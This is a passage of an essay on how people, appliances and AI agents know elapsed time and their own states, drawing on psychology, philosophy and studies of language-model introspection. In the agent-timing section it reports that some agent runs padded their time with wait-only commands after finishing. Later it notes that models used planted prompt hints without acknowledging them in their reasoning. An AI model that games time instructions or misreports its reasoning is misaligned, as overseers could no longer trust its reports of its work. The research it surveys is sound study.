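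Attention also matters in the model, since people who stop attending to the time may miss some of the pulses. Psychologists therefore distinguish prospective judgements, where people know in advance that they will have to judge the duration, from retrospective ones, where they don't. Richard Block and Dan Zakay, who pooled the results of many experiments in 1997, found that retrospective judgements tend to be shorter and to vary more. In a later review with Peter Hancock, they found that a demanding task makes an interval seem shorter to people who are keeping track of the time but longer to people who are not. This is probably because people who aren't keeping track go by how much they remember happening. The person in the kitchen had no reason to time the soup until somebody asked, so "about a minute and a half" probably rests more on memory than on a count.

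In 1868 the German physiologist Karl Vierordt reported a different error, now called Vierordt's law, in which people tend to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones. Whether an interval counts as short or long depends on what else they have been judging. In *Temporal context calibrates interval timing* (2010), Mehrdad Jazayeri and Michael Shadlen had people reproduce intervals between about half a second and 1.2 seconds long. One interval, of about 0.85 seconds, was the longest in one set and the shortest in another. People made it too short when it came in the first set and too long in the second.

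They behaved as if they were combining an uncertain measurement with what they expected. Suppose recent intervals have averaged 60 seconds, and someone gives that average a weight of 0.25 and their sense of the present interval a weight of 0.75. They will judge 90 seconds to be 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 82.5 seconds, and 30 seconds to be 37.5. If their sense of time is noisy enough, this weighting reduces their average error, so the bias towards the average can be a sign that they are using evidence sensibly. Stefan Glasauer and Zhuanghua Shi (2021) found that the bias shrinks when the intervals change gradually instead of randomly, so the law partly reflects how experimenters order their trials.

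Some theories explain how the brain tells time without a pacemaker. One holds that many groups of neurons oscillate at different rates, and that the brain recognises a duration by which groups peak together at its end. Another compares the brain to a pond. After a stone falls in, the ripples keep changing, so someone who knew the patterns could tell how long ago it fell, even though the pond contains no counter. Uma Karmarkar and Dean Buonomano (2007) tested this by playing an irrelevant tone shortly before the interval that people had to judge. A stopwatch that restarts for each interval should not be affected, but ripples left by the first tone would disturb those of the second. The extra tone impaired judgements of intervals lasting about a tenth of a second, but not a full second. Different mechanisms may therefore handle different lengths of time. If the pond is the better comparison,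 a person can know roughly how much time has passed without having a number in the head like the one in the oven's timer.

### Two months without a clock

In July 1962 the French geologist Michel Siffre went to live in a cave in the Alps without a clock or a calendar. Whenever he woke, ate or was about to sleep, he telephoned his colleagues on the surface, who wrote down the time without telling him. They called him on 14 September, after about 60 days, to end the experiment. He thought it was 20 August and that he had been underground for about 35 days.

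Siffre also tried to count from 1 to 120 at one number per second. He once took about five minutes, or two and a half seconds per number. He reported that his body temperature fell as low as 34°C in the cave, so the cold may have slowed his counting, as it did the divers'. He was only one man, and nobody can separate the effects of cold, darkness and solitude in his case.

His colleagues' records showed that Siffre slept and woke on a cycle of about 24 and a half hours, which makes nearly 59 cycles in 60 days. If he had counted each cycle as a day, he would have been wrong by little more than a day, so he can't have been treating every long sleep as a night. His body kept fairly good time, and a colleague could have used a list of his phone calls to work out the date. But Siffre had no access to this timekeeping as a count of days, much as someone can see 28 people without knowing that there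 are 28.

### Agents that look for the time

A third case is the language model, a program that continues a text by producing small pieces called tokens. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it work on a task by running commands and reading the results. The computer has a clock, but the model ordinarily has access to the time only if it appears in the text. The model also can't easily work out how much time has passed from its own output. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that producing 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on one machine and twenty on another, and the text may not show which machine is being used.

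Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks without any timing information and asked them to estimate each task's duration before and after doing it. Beforehand, GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long, while two smaller open models tended to guess too low. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. OLMo3-7B, one of the small models, estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken 27, but its guesses were no higher for long tasks than for short ones, so it was right only by luck, like the stuck thermometer.

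The models also had to say which of two tasks would take longer. In eleven of the pairs, the task labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 got only two of these right, apparently because it judged duration by difficulty.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, reached a more favourable conclusion, that models can perceive the passage of time. They suggested that a model can convert the length of a text into a duration:

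time taken = number of tokens × seconds per token.

At 0.02 seconds per token, a reply of 300 tokens would take six seconds. The researchers showed six models pairs of replies of very different lengths, told them that one model had produced both at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models were right between 67 and 92 per cent of the time, and nearly always right when they also got the token counts. But someone who judges that the longer of two letters took longer to write is making a sensible inference from length, without perceiving any time. These models could do better than Garikaparthi's partly because they were told the speed was constant and only had to say which reply took longer, not how long it took.

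Wang and colleagues then added times that contradicted the lengths, so that the longer reply appeared to have been quicker. When the token counts were also shown, the two models designed for extended reasoning followed the stated times in at least 94 per cent of cases. The two smallest models did so in fewer than 17 per cent, mostly keeping to the rule of thumb that a longer reply takes more time, even though the stated times were better evidence.

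Agents at work usually have something better. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) studied three agents: Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In one experiment, they asked each agent how long it had taken on each of 23 tasks that it had finished without a time limit. They expressed errors as factors, so an error of 2 means an estimate of double or half the true time.

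When an agent could call a tool that gave the elapsed time, its answers were almost exact. Without the tool, they were still fairly close, because the record of the session contained many clues, such as file dates and test reports that end with how many seconds the tests took. The researchers then gave each model a copy of its record without the timestamps and other time cues. Sol's typical error rose about fivefold, from 1.07 to 5.38. Astra's rose 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to about 2.6.

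The agents had evidently been reading the time off their records, not keeping it. The exact size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the stripped copies also lacked the models' encrypted reasoning. When an agent answers a science question without looking anything up, it spends most of its time reasoning, and a record without the reasoning leaves little to judge by. That may be partly why most of Sol's and Astra's error came from such questions. Without them, the typical errors were only 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. (The paper's introduction refers to short questions "padded to the requested time", which doesn't fit its statement that these runs had no requested time.)

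Astra's first answers about the stripped records gave no number in 29 of 46 cases, and the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate. Fable left out the number eight times. Sol always gave one, and its estimates were the furthest off. If Astra was declining to guess, it was responding as we would want a person who had lost their watch to respond.

In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of events in a session's record tracked the session's length about as well as the agents' own reports did. People seem to do something similar when they look back on an interval and judge its length by how much happened.

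### Working for as long as someone asks

The main experiment in *AgentTime* instead tested whether agents could work for a set time. The researchers told the agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a full N minutes or hours. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, with a different requested time for each run, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The agents could check a clock, and a timer they couldn't access recorded how long they took. Running times were typically off by a factor of 2.86 for Fable, 1.77 for Sol and 1.18 for Astra. Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, and Fable in 4 per cent.

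Fable tended to run over on short requests and stop early on long ones, as in Vierordt's law. The researchers attribute this to Fable mostly taking as long as the task needed, a simpler explanation than misjudged time. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12.1 times as long. An agent that works as Fable did will run over on short requests and stop early on long ones even if it never misjudges the time.

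In one run, the researchers asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, wrote that it was checking to pace itself against the 1.25 minutes, and answered after fifteen minutes. Fable could have checked the time at any point, like the reader with a watch who missed the bus.

Good timing doesn't show that an agent spent the time working, either. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose records the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waits. Stopping early doesn't show that an agent is unaware of the time, since it may know that only ten minutes of the hour have passed and stop because it has finished. The experiment therefore measures how well agents follow an instruction about time at least as much as what they know about time. Astra followed the instruction best, but it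 did much worse at predicting how long it would take when it wasn't told how long to work. Those predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.9.

An agent may also be given the right time and not use it. Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in which a user comes back to something that the agent looked up earlier. The agent should look up a share price again after an hour, but it doesn't need to recheck the radius of the Earth. The researchers kept about 3,000 cases on which human judges largely agreed, and scored 18 models so that guessing would earn 50 per cent. The best model scored just over 55 per cent without timestamps, and none scored above 65 per cent with them. Most models reacted to the timestamps by looking things up more often, whether or not they needed to. These models are older than the three in *AgentTime*,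 and the smaller ones that the researchers trained on such cases improved a great deal, so the weakness may not be permanent.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, came close to building a Mr Truetemp for time. They fed the number of seconds elapsed into a small model's internal processing rather than its text, and trained the model to choose actions such as whether to refresh stored data. It chose correctly in 93 per cent of cases. When the researchers swapped in elapsed times from other cases, it scored 33 per cent, below the 55 per cent it scored with no time at all. It had followed the wrong times, as the oven clocks did on the slow grid.

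### A better timer that knows less

If knowing how much time has passed depended on accuracy alone, the oven would rank first. Even in early 2018, its countdown would have been off by a few thousandths of a second, while a person may be off by ten seconds in a minute and an agent without cues by a factor of two or more.

A poor timer can still know roughly how much time has passed, because the accuracy needed depends on the claim. The person in the kitchen said "about a minute and a half", not "ninety seconds". If their errors have no overall bias and a standard deviation of 15 per cent (13.5 seconds on 90), they will be right about 97 times in 100 when they claim that the soup has been in for between one and two minutes. Dretske's requirement of certainty might still exclude this. But they can be surer that it hasn't been ten minutes, and it would be strange to deny that they know that.

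The person can also use a rough figure to conclude that there is time to make toast, or that the soup won't be hot yet. If the soup is already boiling over, they can infer that it has been in longer than they thought, and if they keep finding that their minutes are too long, they can start to allow for it. The oven's number, though more accurate, can only go down by one or end the heating.

The agents don't keep time well, but they are often good at working out how much has passed. An agent that subtracts one file's date from another's has a reason for its answer, and could withdraw that answer if it learned that the computer's clock was wrong. This makes it much more like a person reading a clock than like the microwave. If such cues are gone, any figure it gives may be little more than a guess, even if it is right. So the same agent might know how long one task took but not the next, depending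 on what the record contains.

Others can read that record too. In *AgentTime*, researchers asked "how long did it take you?" The model did about as well when they rebuilt the record and sent it in afresh as when the agent continued from its own finished session, so whatever the agent used to answer was in the log.

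## Knowing one's own states

An agent that uses its log to work out how long it has been running learns something about itself, but anyone else with the log could learn the same thing. People seem to know some things about themselves in another way. The person in the kitchen doesn't check a record to find out that they feel cold or are unsure about the soup.

Some machines also register their own condition. An oven has a switch that responds to its own door, and many appliances display a code when a part fails. Whether any of this is self-knowledge depends on how much we ask for, and each line of this list asks for more than the one above it:

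1. It has a state. The strip in a thermostat is bent, or the door of an oven is open.
2. Something else in it tracks that state, as the oven's door switch does.
3. It uses this to correct itself. A computer finds an error in a stored program and loads a fresh copy.
4. It takes the information to be about itself. Someone smells burning and realises that it is their own sleeve.
5. It can say how it knows. The same person adds that they felt the heat on their wrist.

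### From the bent strip to the stuck valve

A thermostat has states, but it does nothing else on the list. It seems better to count one state as tracking another only if that is its purpose, since otherwise the second domino in a row would be monitoring the first. The thermostat's switch closes when its strip bends far enough, but the switch's purpose is to run the heating. If its contacts weld together, the heating stays on and nothing in the thermostat detects the fault. McCarthy ascribed three beliefs about the room to the thermostat but none about itself, such as a belief that it believes the room is too hot.

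The microwave comes closer to knowing its own states. Its door switch is there to register whether the door is open, and the oven cuts the power when the door opens. Some models also show a code such as "SE" when a key on the panel sticks. The oven responds to these conditions but doesn't correct them by shutting the door or freeing the key. It also registers only the few conditions its designers wired it to detect.

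In one of McCarthy's examples, an operating system computes a checksum of itself every few minutes. In the simplest version, it adds up the numbers that make up the stored program and compares the total with one recorded earlier. If the numbers are 12, 7 and 30, the total is 49. If a fault changes the 7 to a 9, the total becomes 51. The mismatch shows that something has changed, but not what. If two faults change the 12 to 13 and the 7 to 6, the total is still 49 and the check misses the damage. A system that finds a mismatch can repair itself by reloading the program from a disk.

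McCarthy treated such checks as a simple form of introspection, which he defined as coming to have beliefs about one's own mental state. Another of his examples is a program that checks whether it has a piece of information and asks for it if it doesn't. He thought introspection should be easier for programs than for people, because a program's whole memory is open to inspection. A program could also predict its own actions by simulating itself. He concluded that this simulation has to be slower than acting, because a program that got the prediction in time could do the opposite.

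The checksum is also an odd example of introspection, because a second computer with a copy of the program's memory could do the same sum and get the same answer. Philosophers usually reserve "introspection" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that an outside observer doesn't have.

McCarthy's own heating system couldn't check itself. One day it was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller was trying to turn off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. Until the plumber came back with a new valve, the household managed by turning everything off, letting the whole house cool, and then letting both floors warm up together.

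The system couldn't close the valve and, as a separate shortcoming, didn't know that it couldn't. It was physically able to do what the household did, but it had nothing that detected that its command had failed. McCarthy wanted a system that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report its failures and adapt to them. He thought this was practical because plumbers were getting more expensive and microcomputers cheaper.

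With a flow meter on the pipe, the controller could detect that water is still flowing a minute after it signaled the valve to shut, record that the valve is stuck, and turn off the furnace. This system would track its own condition and compensate for the fault. We would naturally say that it knows a valve is stuck, though it is less clear that it knows the valve is its own.

### The shopper with the torn sack

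The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry went round the counter, but he never caught up. Then he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped to deal with the sack in his own trolley.

Before Perry realised that he was the shopper with the torn sack, he already believed, correctly, that this shopper was making a mess. That was a true belief about himself, but he lacked the belief he would express by saying "I am making a mess", and he stopped only when he gained it. Perry argued that no description can replace "I". Even believing that John Perry was making a mess wouldn't have made him look in his trolley if he had forgotten his own name.

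The sentence about the robot in the cellar, which knew that it had been switched off for a year, is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the robot reads in a logbook that unit 12 has been off for a year, but does not realise that it is unit 12. It knows that unit 12 was off, and it is unit 12, so in one sense it knows of itself that it was off. Most readers would take the sentence to mean that the robot also realises that it was the one switched off.

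A fault code resembles the belief that Perry started with. A server might control the heating in a hundred buildings, including the one it stands in. When the code "valve 7 stuck" arrives, the server turns off furnace 7. It would do the same for its own building, because its program doesn't distinguish that building from the other 99.

An oven's door switch seems closer to "I", since it connects to just one door and the oven acts on it at once. Perry later observed that a creature whose information is always about itself doesn't need to represent itself, just as people who never hear about the weather elsewhere can say "it's raining" without thinking about where. So the oven can use its switch well without an "I". But unlike Perry, who eventually worked out that the torn sack was his own, the oven could never work out whose door was open if somebody moved its switch to the garage door.

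McCarthy listed what a machine would need for better self-knowledge. He suggested that the most primitive form of self-consciousness is having many quantities that one can nearly always observe or control, such as the positions of one's joints. A more advanced machine has a term "I" for something that, like other objects, has a location and other ordinary properties. A still more advanced machine treats "I" as one actor among others. The most advanced machine on his list can also apply words such as "believes", "wants" and "can" to "I", and can think about past situations and possible future ones. His heating system would have needed both "I" and "can" to know that it couldn't close the valve.

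Having an "I" lets a machine combine information from different sources. If someone tells a robot that unit 12 has a weak battery, and the robot knows that it is unit 12, it can decide to go to the charger instead of climbing the stairs. Schubert, in *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, thinks philosophers have made too much of the word "I". On his view, it refers to whoever utters it, and corresponds to a symbol for the speaker in the speaker's own model of the world.

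Schubert asked Google's language model Gemini what sort of being it was, how it came to exist and what it could perceive. He credits it with "objective self-awareness" because it accurately described itself as an object of a certain kind. He also points out that one of its developers could have given the same answers with "Gemini" in place of "I", and that Gemini can give them because engineers designed and trained it to. A system like this can use "I" fluently even if it isn't tracking its present condition. The oven tracks its door without using "I", so these abilities don't have to develop in the order listed.

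### How do people know what they think?

Philosophers disagree about how people find out their own mental states. In 1968 Armstrong proposed that introspection is an inner sense, in which one part of the brain scans another. He later gave the example of a lorry driver who realises that he has been driving for miles without being aware of it. The driver must have seen the road, or he would have crashed. On Armstrong's account, he perceived the road but not his own perceptions. William Lycan developed the idea into a theory of internal monitors, which pass on information about a creature's mental states so that it can coordinate its actions.

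If people know their own states by monitoring them, self-knowledge is the same kind of thing as a flow meter on a pipe, but far more elaborate. This would easily explain why people fail to notice some of their own states and are wrong about others, since any monitor can miss things or break down. Armstrong held that a mental state and the scanning of it are distinct, so either could occur without the other.

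Sydney Shoemaker argued against this last claim. If our beliefs were as separate from our awareness of them as trees are from our seeing them, there could be a rational man, whom Shoemaker called George, who understood what belief is but was blind to his own beliefs. He could discover them only by watching his own behaviour, as other people must. Being rational, George can see that it would be absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." So whenever he is prepared to say that it is raining, he will also say, if asked, that he believes it. He will tell people what he believes whenever this helps him cooperate with them. Nothing he does would distinguish him from someone who knows his own beliefs, so Shoemaker concluded that George isn't blind to them.

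Gareth Evans had already described a method George could use. If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same facts as if they had asked whether there will be one. Likewise, if someone asks whether I believe the soup is hot, I can answer by thinking about the steam and how long it has been heating, without needing to inspect my mind.

A machine could copy this method very easily. Suppose someone gives the talking thermometer a recording of the words "I believe that" to play before each temperature. If we counted its readings as beliefs, its reports of them would always be correct, and it wouldn't need a scanner. But it couldn't answer if we asked whether it was really nineteen degrees or the thermometer only believed so. Evans himself thought the method gives self-knowledge only to someone who understands what it is for anybody, including other people,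 to think something.

The method doesn't cover everything people know about themselves either. I can find out what I believe about the soup by thinking about it, but I can't find out that way whether I am nervous about the dinner or what made me believe the soup is hot. Armstrong's defenders could therefore concede that inner monitoring doesn't explain knowledge of beliefs like George's, and still use it to explain knowledge of feelings and much else.

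Dretske raised a further difficulty in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* (2003). A zombie here is a being that behaves as we do but isn't aware of anything. When I look at the soup I am aware of it, but I can't learn that I am from anything about the soup, which would steam in the same way if nobody saw it. Looking inward doesn't help, because whatever I find there is one more thing I am aware of, and the same problem arises. Dretske accepted that we know we aren't zombies, but he couldn't find anything in what we are aware of that gives us this knowledge. Almost anybody can say how they know that the kitchen is cold. If Dretske is right, it is much harder to say how they know that they are aware of the cold, so we can't deny that people have self-knowledge just because they can't explain how they got it.

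### Stockings and photographs

Psychologists have tested some of the explanations people give for their own choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described a study in which 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it.

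In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and later named products. The researchers expected those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" to name the detergent Tide. Across several pairs, memorising the words raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Students who named Tide tended to say they chose it because it was the best-known detergent, or because their mother used it. Outsiders who only heard about a situation tended to give the same explanations as the people involved. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe what causes their judgements, but infer the causes from common ideas about what affects such judgements. They still accepted that people know a good deal about what they are feeling, attending to and planning.

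The stocking study is weaker evidence than it seems. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) pointed out that the shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right. If they tended to switch to a later pair whenever it seemed at least as good, they would choose the last pair most often. Shoppers who said that the last pair seemed better knitted could then have been giving their real reason, and its position would explain only why they looked at it last.

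Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem by secretly swapping what people had chosen. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants immediately noticed only about 13 per cent of the switches. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent.

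People explained choices they hadn't made in about as much detail, and with about as much confidence, as choices they had made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had really chosen wasn't wearing any. Some participants had only two seconds to look at each pair, but many of those who could look for as long as they wanted missed the switch too. The experiment shows that people can sincerely report reasons that can't have been theirs, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about which face they prefer while they are looking at both. The person in the kitchen is therefore probably more reliable in saying that it feels like a minute and a half than in explaining why.

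### The robot that heard its own voice

In 2015 Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute gave a puzzle to three small humanoid Nao robots. They told the robots that two of them had received a "dumbing pill" that would stop them from speaking, and that the other had received a harmless pill. An experimenter had actually silenced two of them by pressing a button. When the experimenter asked which pill they had received, none of the robots had enough information to tell, so each tried to say that it didn't know. Only one made a sound, and after hearing itself, it said it now knew that it hadn't received the dumbing pill.

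The robot's software represented its beliefs as sentences and derived new ones by logical proof. In outline, the proof went like this:

1. Anyone who has received the dumbing pill can't speak.
2. I have just spoken.
3. So I haven't received the dumbing pill.

The robot had to attribute the voice to itself, not just believe that some robot had spoken, much as Perry had to realize that he was the shopper making a mess. The logic the team used includes a special symbol for the reasoner. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed the puzzle ten years earlier to tell self-conscious beings from robots and zombies. Since a robot solved it, either this robot was self-conscious or the puzzle doesn't separate self-conscious beings from robots. Bringsjord, who doubts that machines can have experiences, didn't claim that this one had any.

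The researchers had designed the robot for this puzzle and supplied the rule about the pill, so its success doesn't show that it could learn anything else about itself. Its evidence was also available to everyone in the room, so a bystander who saw which robot had spoken could have given the same proof with "that robot" in place of "I". People learn about themselves this way too, for instance when they hear that their own voice is hoarse. We could call the robot's conclusion a small piece of self-knowledge, but the robot didn't reach it by introspection.

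### A model that reads its own sentence

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept something similar as a minimal form of introspection. A model's sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Whoever runs the model chooses the setting, and the model has no direct access to it. Comșa and Shanahan asked a version of Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high".

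They define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer. They don't count another case as introspection, in which Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described how it had composed it. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't do, and the description most likely came from what human writers say about their work.

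Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, answer with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but this isn't introspection. The researchers propose that an AI introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. They also tested four newer models, which nearly always called their sampling temperature high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and no better than chance.

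The same problem arises with grammar. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can check whether the sentences it calls grammatical are also the ones it assigns higher probability. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made this comparison for 21 models. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The researchers found no such advantage. Felix Binder and colleagues had found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predict it better than other models trained on the same facts, so some access may be possible with training.

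### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took a more direct approach. Besides accuracy and a causal connection between the state and the report, he requires that the connection be internal, so that the model doesn't just read its state off its own output. This excludes the temperature example. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and it says that it is thinking about love, the stimulation may only have made it use the word.

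A model turns text into an answer by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Lindsey recorded these while Anthropic's Claude models prepared to talk about a given word, and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that stood for that one concept. He told a model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, and added the pattern to its activations while asking whether it detected one. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it noticed the injection before it had used the word. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

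The model failed in most trials. When "ocean" was injected, for example, it denied detecting any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the trick with the photographs. He inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, whereas most of Johansson's participants accepted choices they hadn't made. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer must have depended on those earlier activations and not only on the text.

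The model may know only that something is unusual. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Alibaba's Qwen detected 54 per cent of the injections at the most favourable layer, but it named the right concept no more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of its wrong answers. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also reports that detecting an injection and identifying its concept involve separate circuits.

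It is also doubtful that the models take the disturbance to be their own. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether another model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at a layer where it did distinguish the two, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It said "yes" to the main question more often than that, so they still think it detected something.

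Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two of the models that had seemed good at detecting injections often reported one in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. A very simple rule could produce the same reports, such as one that works like a fault code and prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of the activations passes a threshold.

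Some evidence suggests that the mechanism is less crude than that. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked three models to give the place or answer "none". On average the models found the right place in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 10, though the researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best. Random patterns of the same size didn't have this effect, so a threshold on size can't explain it. The researchers also found one small group of components that influences whether a model reports a change and another that helps select the place. When they reset the first group to its undisturbed state, the model tended to answer "none" even when the second group still carried the location.

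Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, got accurate answers when they injected random patterns at four times the size of normal activations. Their model had to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, and it was right in 89.6 per cent of all trials. Half of the trials used random patterns, so it must have been right in at least 79 per cent of those. Strong interference may be easy to locate whatever it consists of.

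They also trained a simple statistical classifier to read the location from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. The classifier even beat chance on an untrained network. A trace of the injection is therefore present long before the model can report it. If an outsider with access to the activations counts, the classifier is also a problem for Song and colleagues' condition, because it matched or beat the model with little compute. On their definition, a model could stop introspecting because somebody had invented a better way to inspect it, even though nothing in the model had changed.

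Models may also fail to report what they have detected. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller Qwen model that usually denied any injection, although its middle layers showed signs of detecting one. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. Its answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, out of a maximum of about 3.2 (log₂ 9). Like Albert in the history quiz, the model seems to have retained more than it reported. Lederman and Mahowald are not convinced that it recognised the concept, because an injection makes a model more likely to mention the concept anyway.

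Even if a model detects its own states, it may not be able to explain its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that judges the evidence on privileged access mixed, describes tests in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The overview compares this with Nisbett and Wilson's participants. In Lindsey's experiments, the models often added details about how an injected thought felt, and sometimes claimed an emotional response to it. His method let him check whether they had named the right concept, but not whether they felt anything.

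## Does knowing require experience, and what do people assume?

Someone who understands exactly how a thermostat works may still object that it tracks the temperature but doesn't *really* know that it's cold. The objector may mean that the thermostat has no beliefs, no reasons, or no grasp of what cold is, but often people seem to mean that it feels nothing.

A thought experiment helps to separate these meanings. Suppose one of Dretske's zombies, which behave just as we do but feel nothing, is in the kitchen. It says that the room is cold, points to the ice on the window, and would withdraw the claim if somebody showed it that the ice was plastic and the thermometer read 25°C. If the ice is real and the room is cold, does the zombie know that it is cold? Anyone who says yes, but denies that a thermostat knows, must be objecting to something other than the thermostat's lack of experience,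 such as its lack of reasons. Those who say no think that knowledge requires experience, and they need to argue for this, since the zombie does everything else that a knower does.

Knowing something can't require having an experience at that moment. A woman in dreamless sleep knows where she lives, as she would show if you woke her and asked. So anyone who ties knowledge to experience needs a weaker requirement. Perhaps a knower must be the sort of thing that has experiences at some time, or perhaps the state of knowing must be one that could become conscious.

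### States that could become conscious

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, defended a "connection principle," which holds that any unconscious mental state that is genuinely about something must be accessible to consciousness, at least in principle. The sleeping woman's knowledge of her address easily meets this condition, but the bend in a thermostat's strip does not, assuming that it could never be part of anyone's conscious thought. Searle had earlier dismissed thermostat beliefs more or less as obviously absurd, and this principle gives him an argument against them.

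Searle's argument starts from what he calls aspectual shape, the particular way in which we always think of a thing. A thirsty man who has never heard of chemistry wants water but doesn't want H₂O, although the same glass would satisfy both desires. Searle thinks the way a state represents its object is essential to its being the state it is. As Kurthen and Linke (2010) summarise the next step in *The ontology of aspectual shape*, nobody can explain these ways of representing things in terms available to an outside observer, such as those of neurophysiology. But Searle holds that a state, while unconscious, consists only of neurophysiology. He concludes that an unconscious state can be a thought about water, and not about H₂O, only because it could give rise to a conscious thought about water.

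A thermostat's bent strip could stand for a cold room, for air below 19 degrees at the sensor, or for slow-moving molecules, and nothing in the device makes one a better interpretation than the others. A person who thinks "it's cold in here" is thinking that the room is cold.

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel points out that Searle treats two claims as one. The first is that only a being that could have conscious thoughts can have any thoughts. The second is that every thought could become conscious. The first, weaker claim is enough to rule out thoughts in a thermostat. Searle needs the second to argue against cognitive scientists, who explain how people speak and see using rules that nobody can bring to mind. Someone could therefore believe in such rules and still agree with Searle about thermostats.

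Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, find little argument for either claim. They describe Searle as relying on the fact that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish states that are really about something from imitations. But Bennett proposed varied behaviour that only a goal can unify, and Brandom proposed a grasp of what follows from what. Both conditions exclude the thermostat without mentioning experience. They may not fully explain the difference between wanting water and wanting H₂O, but inference explains a good part of it, since only someone who knows some chemistry will conclude that the glass contains hydrogen.

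Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that the mere potential to become conscious doesn't do for a state what actual consciousness does. If consciousness gives a thought its aspectual shape, the sleeping woman's knowledge of her address should lose its aspectual shape while she sleeps.

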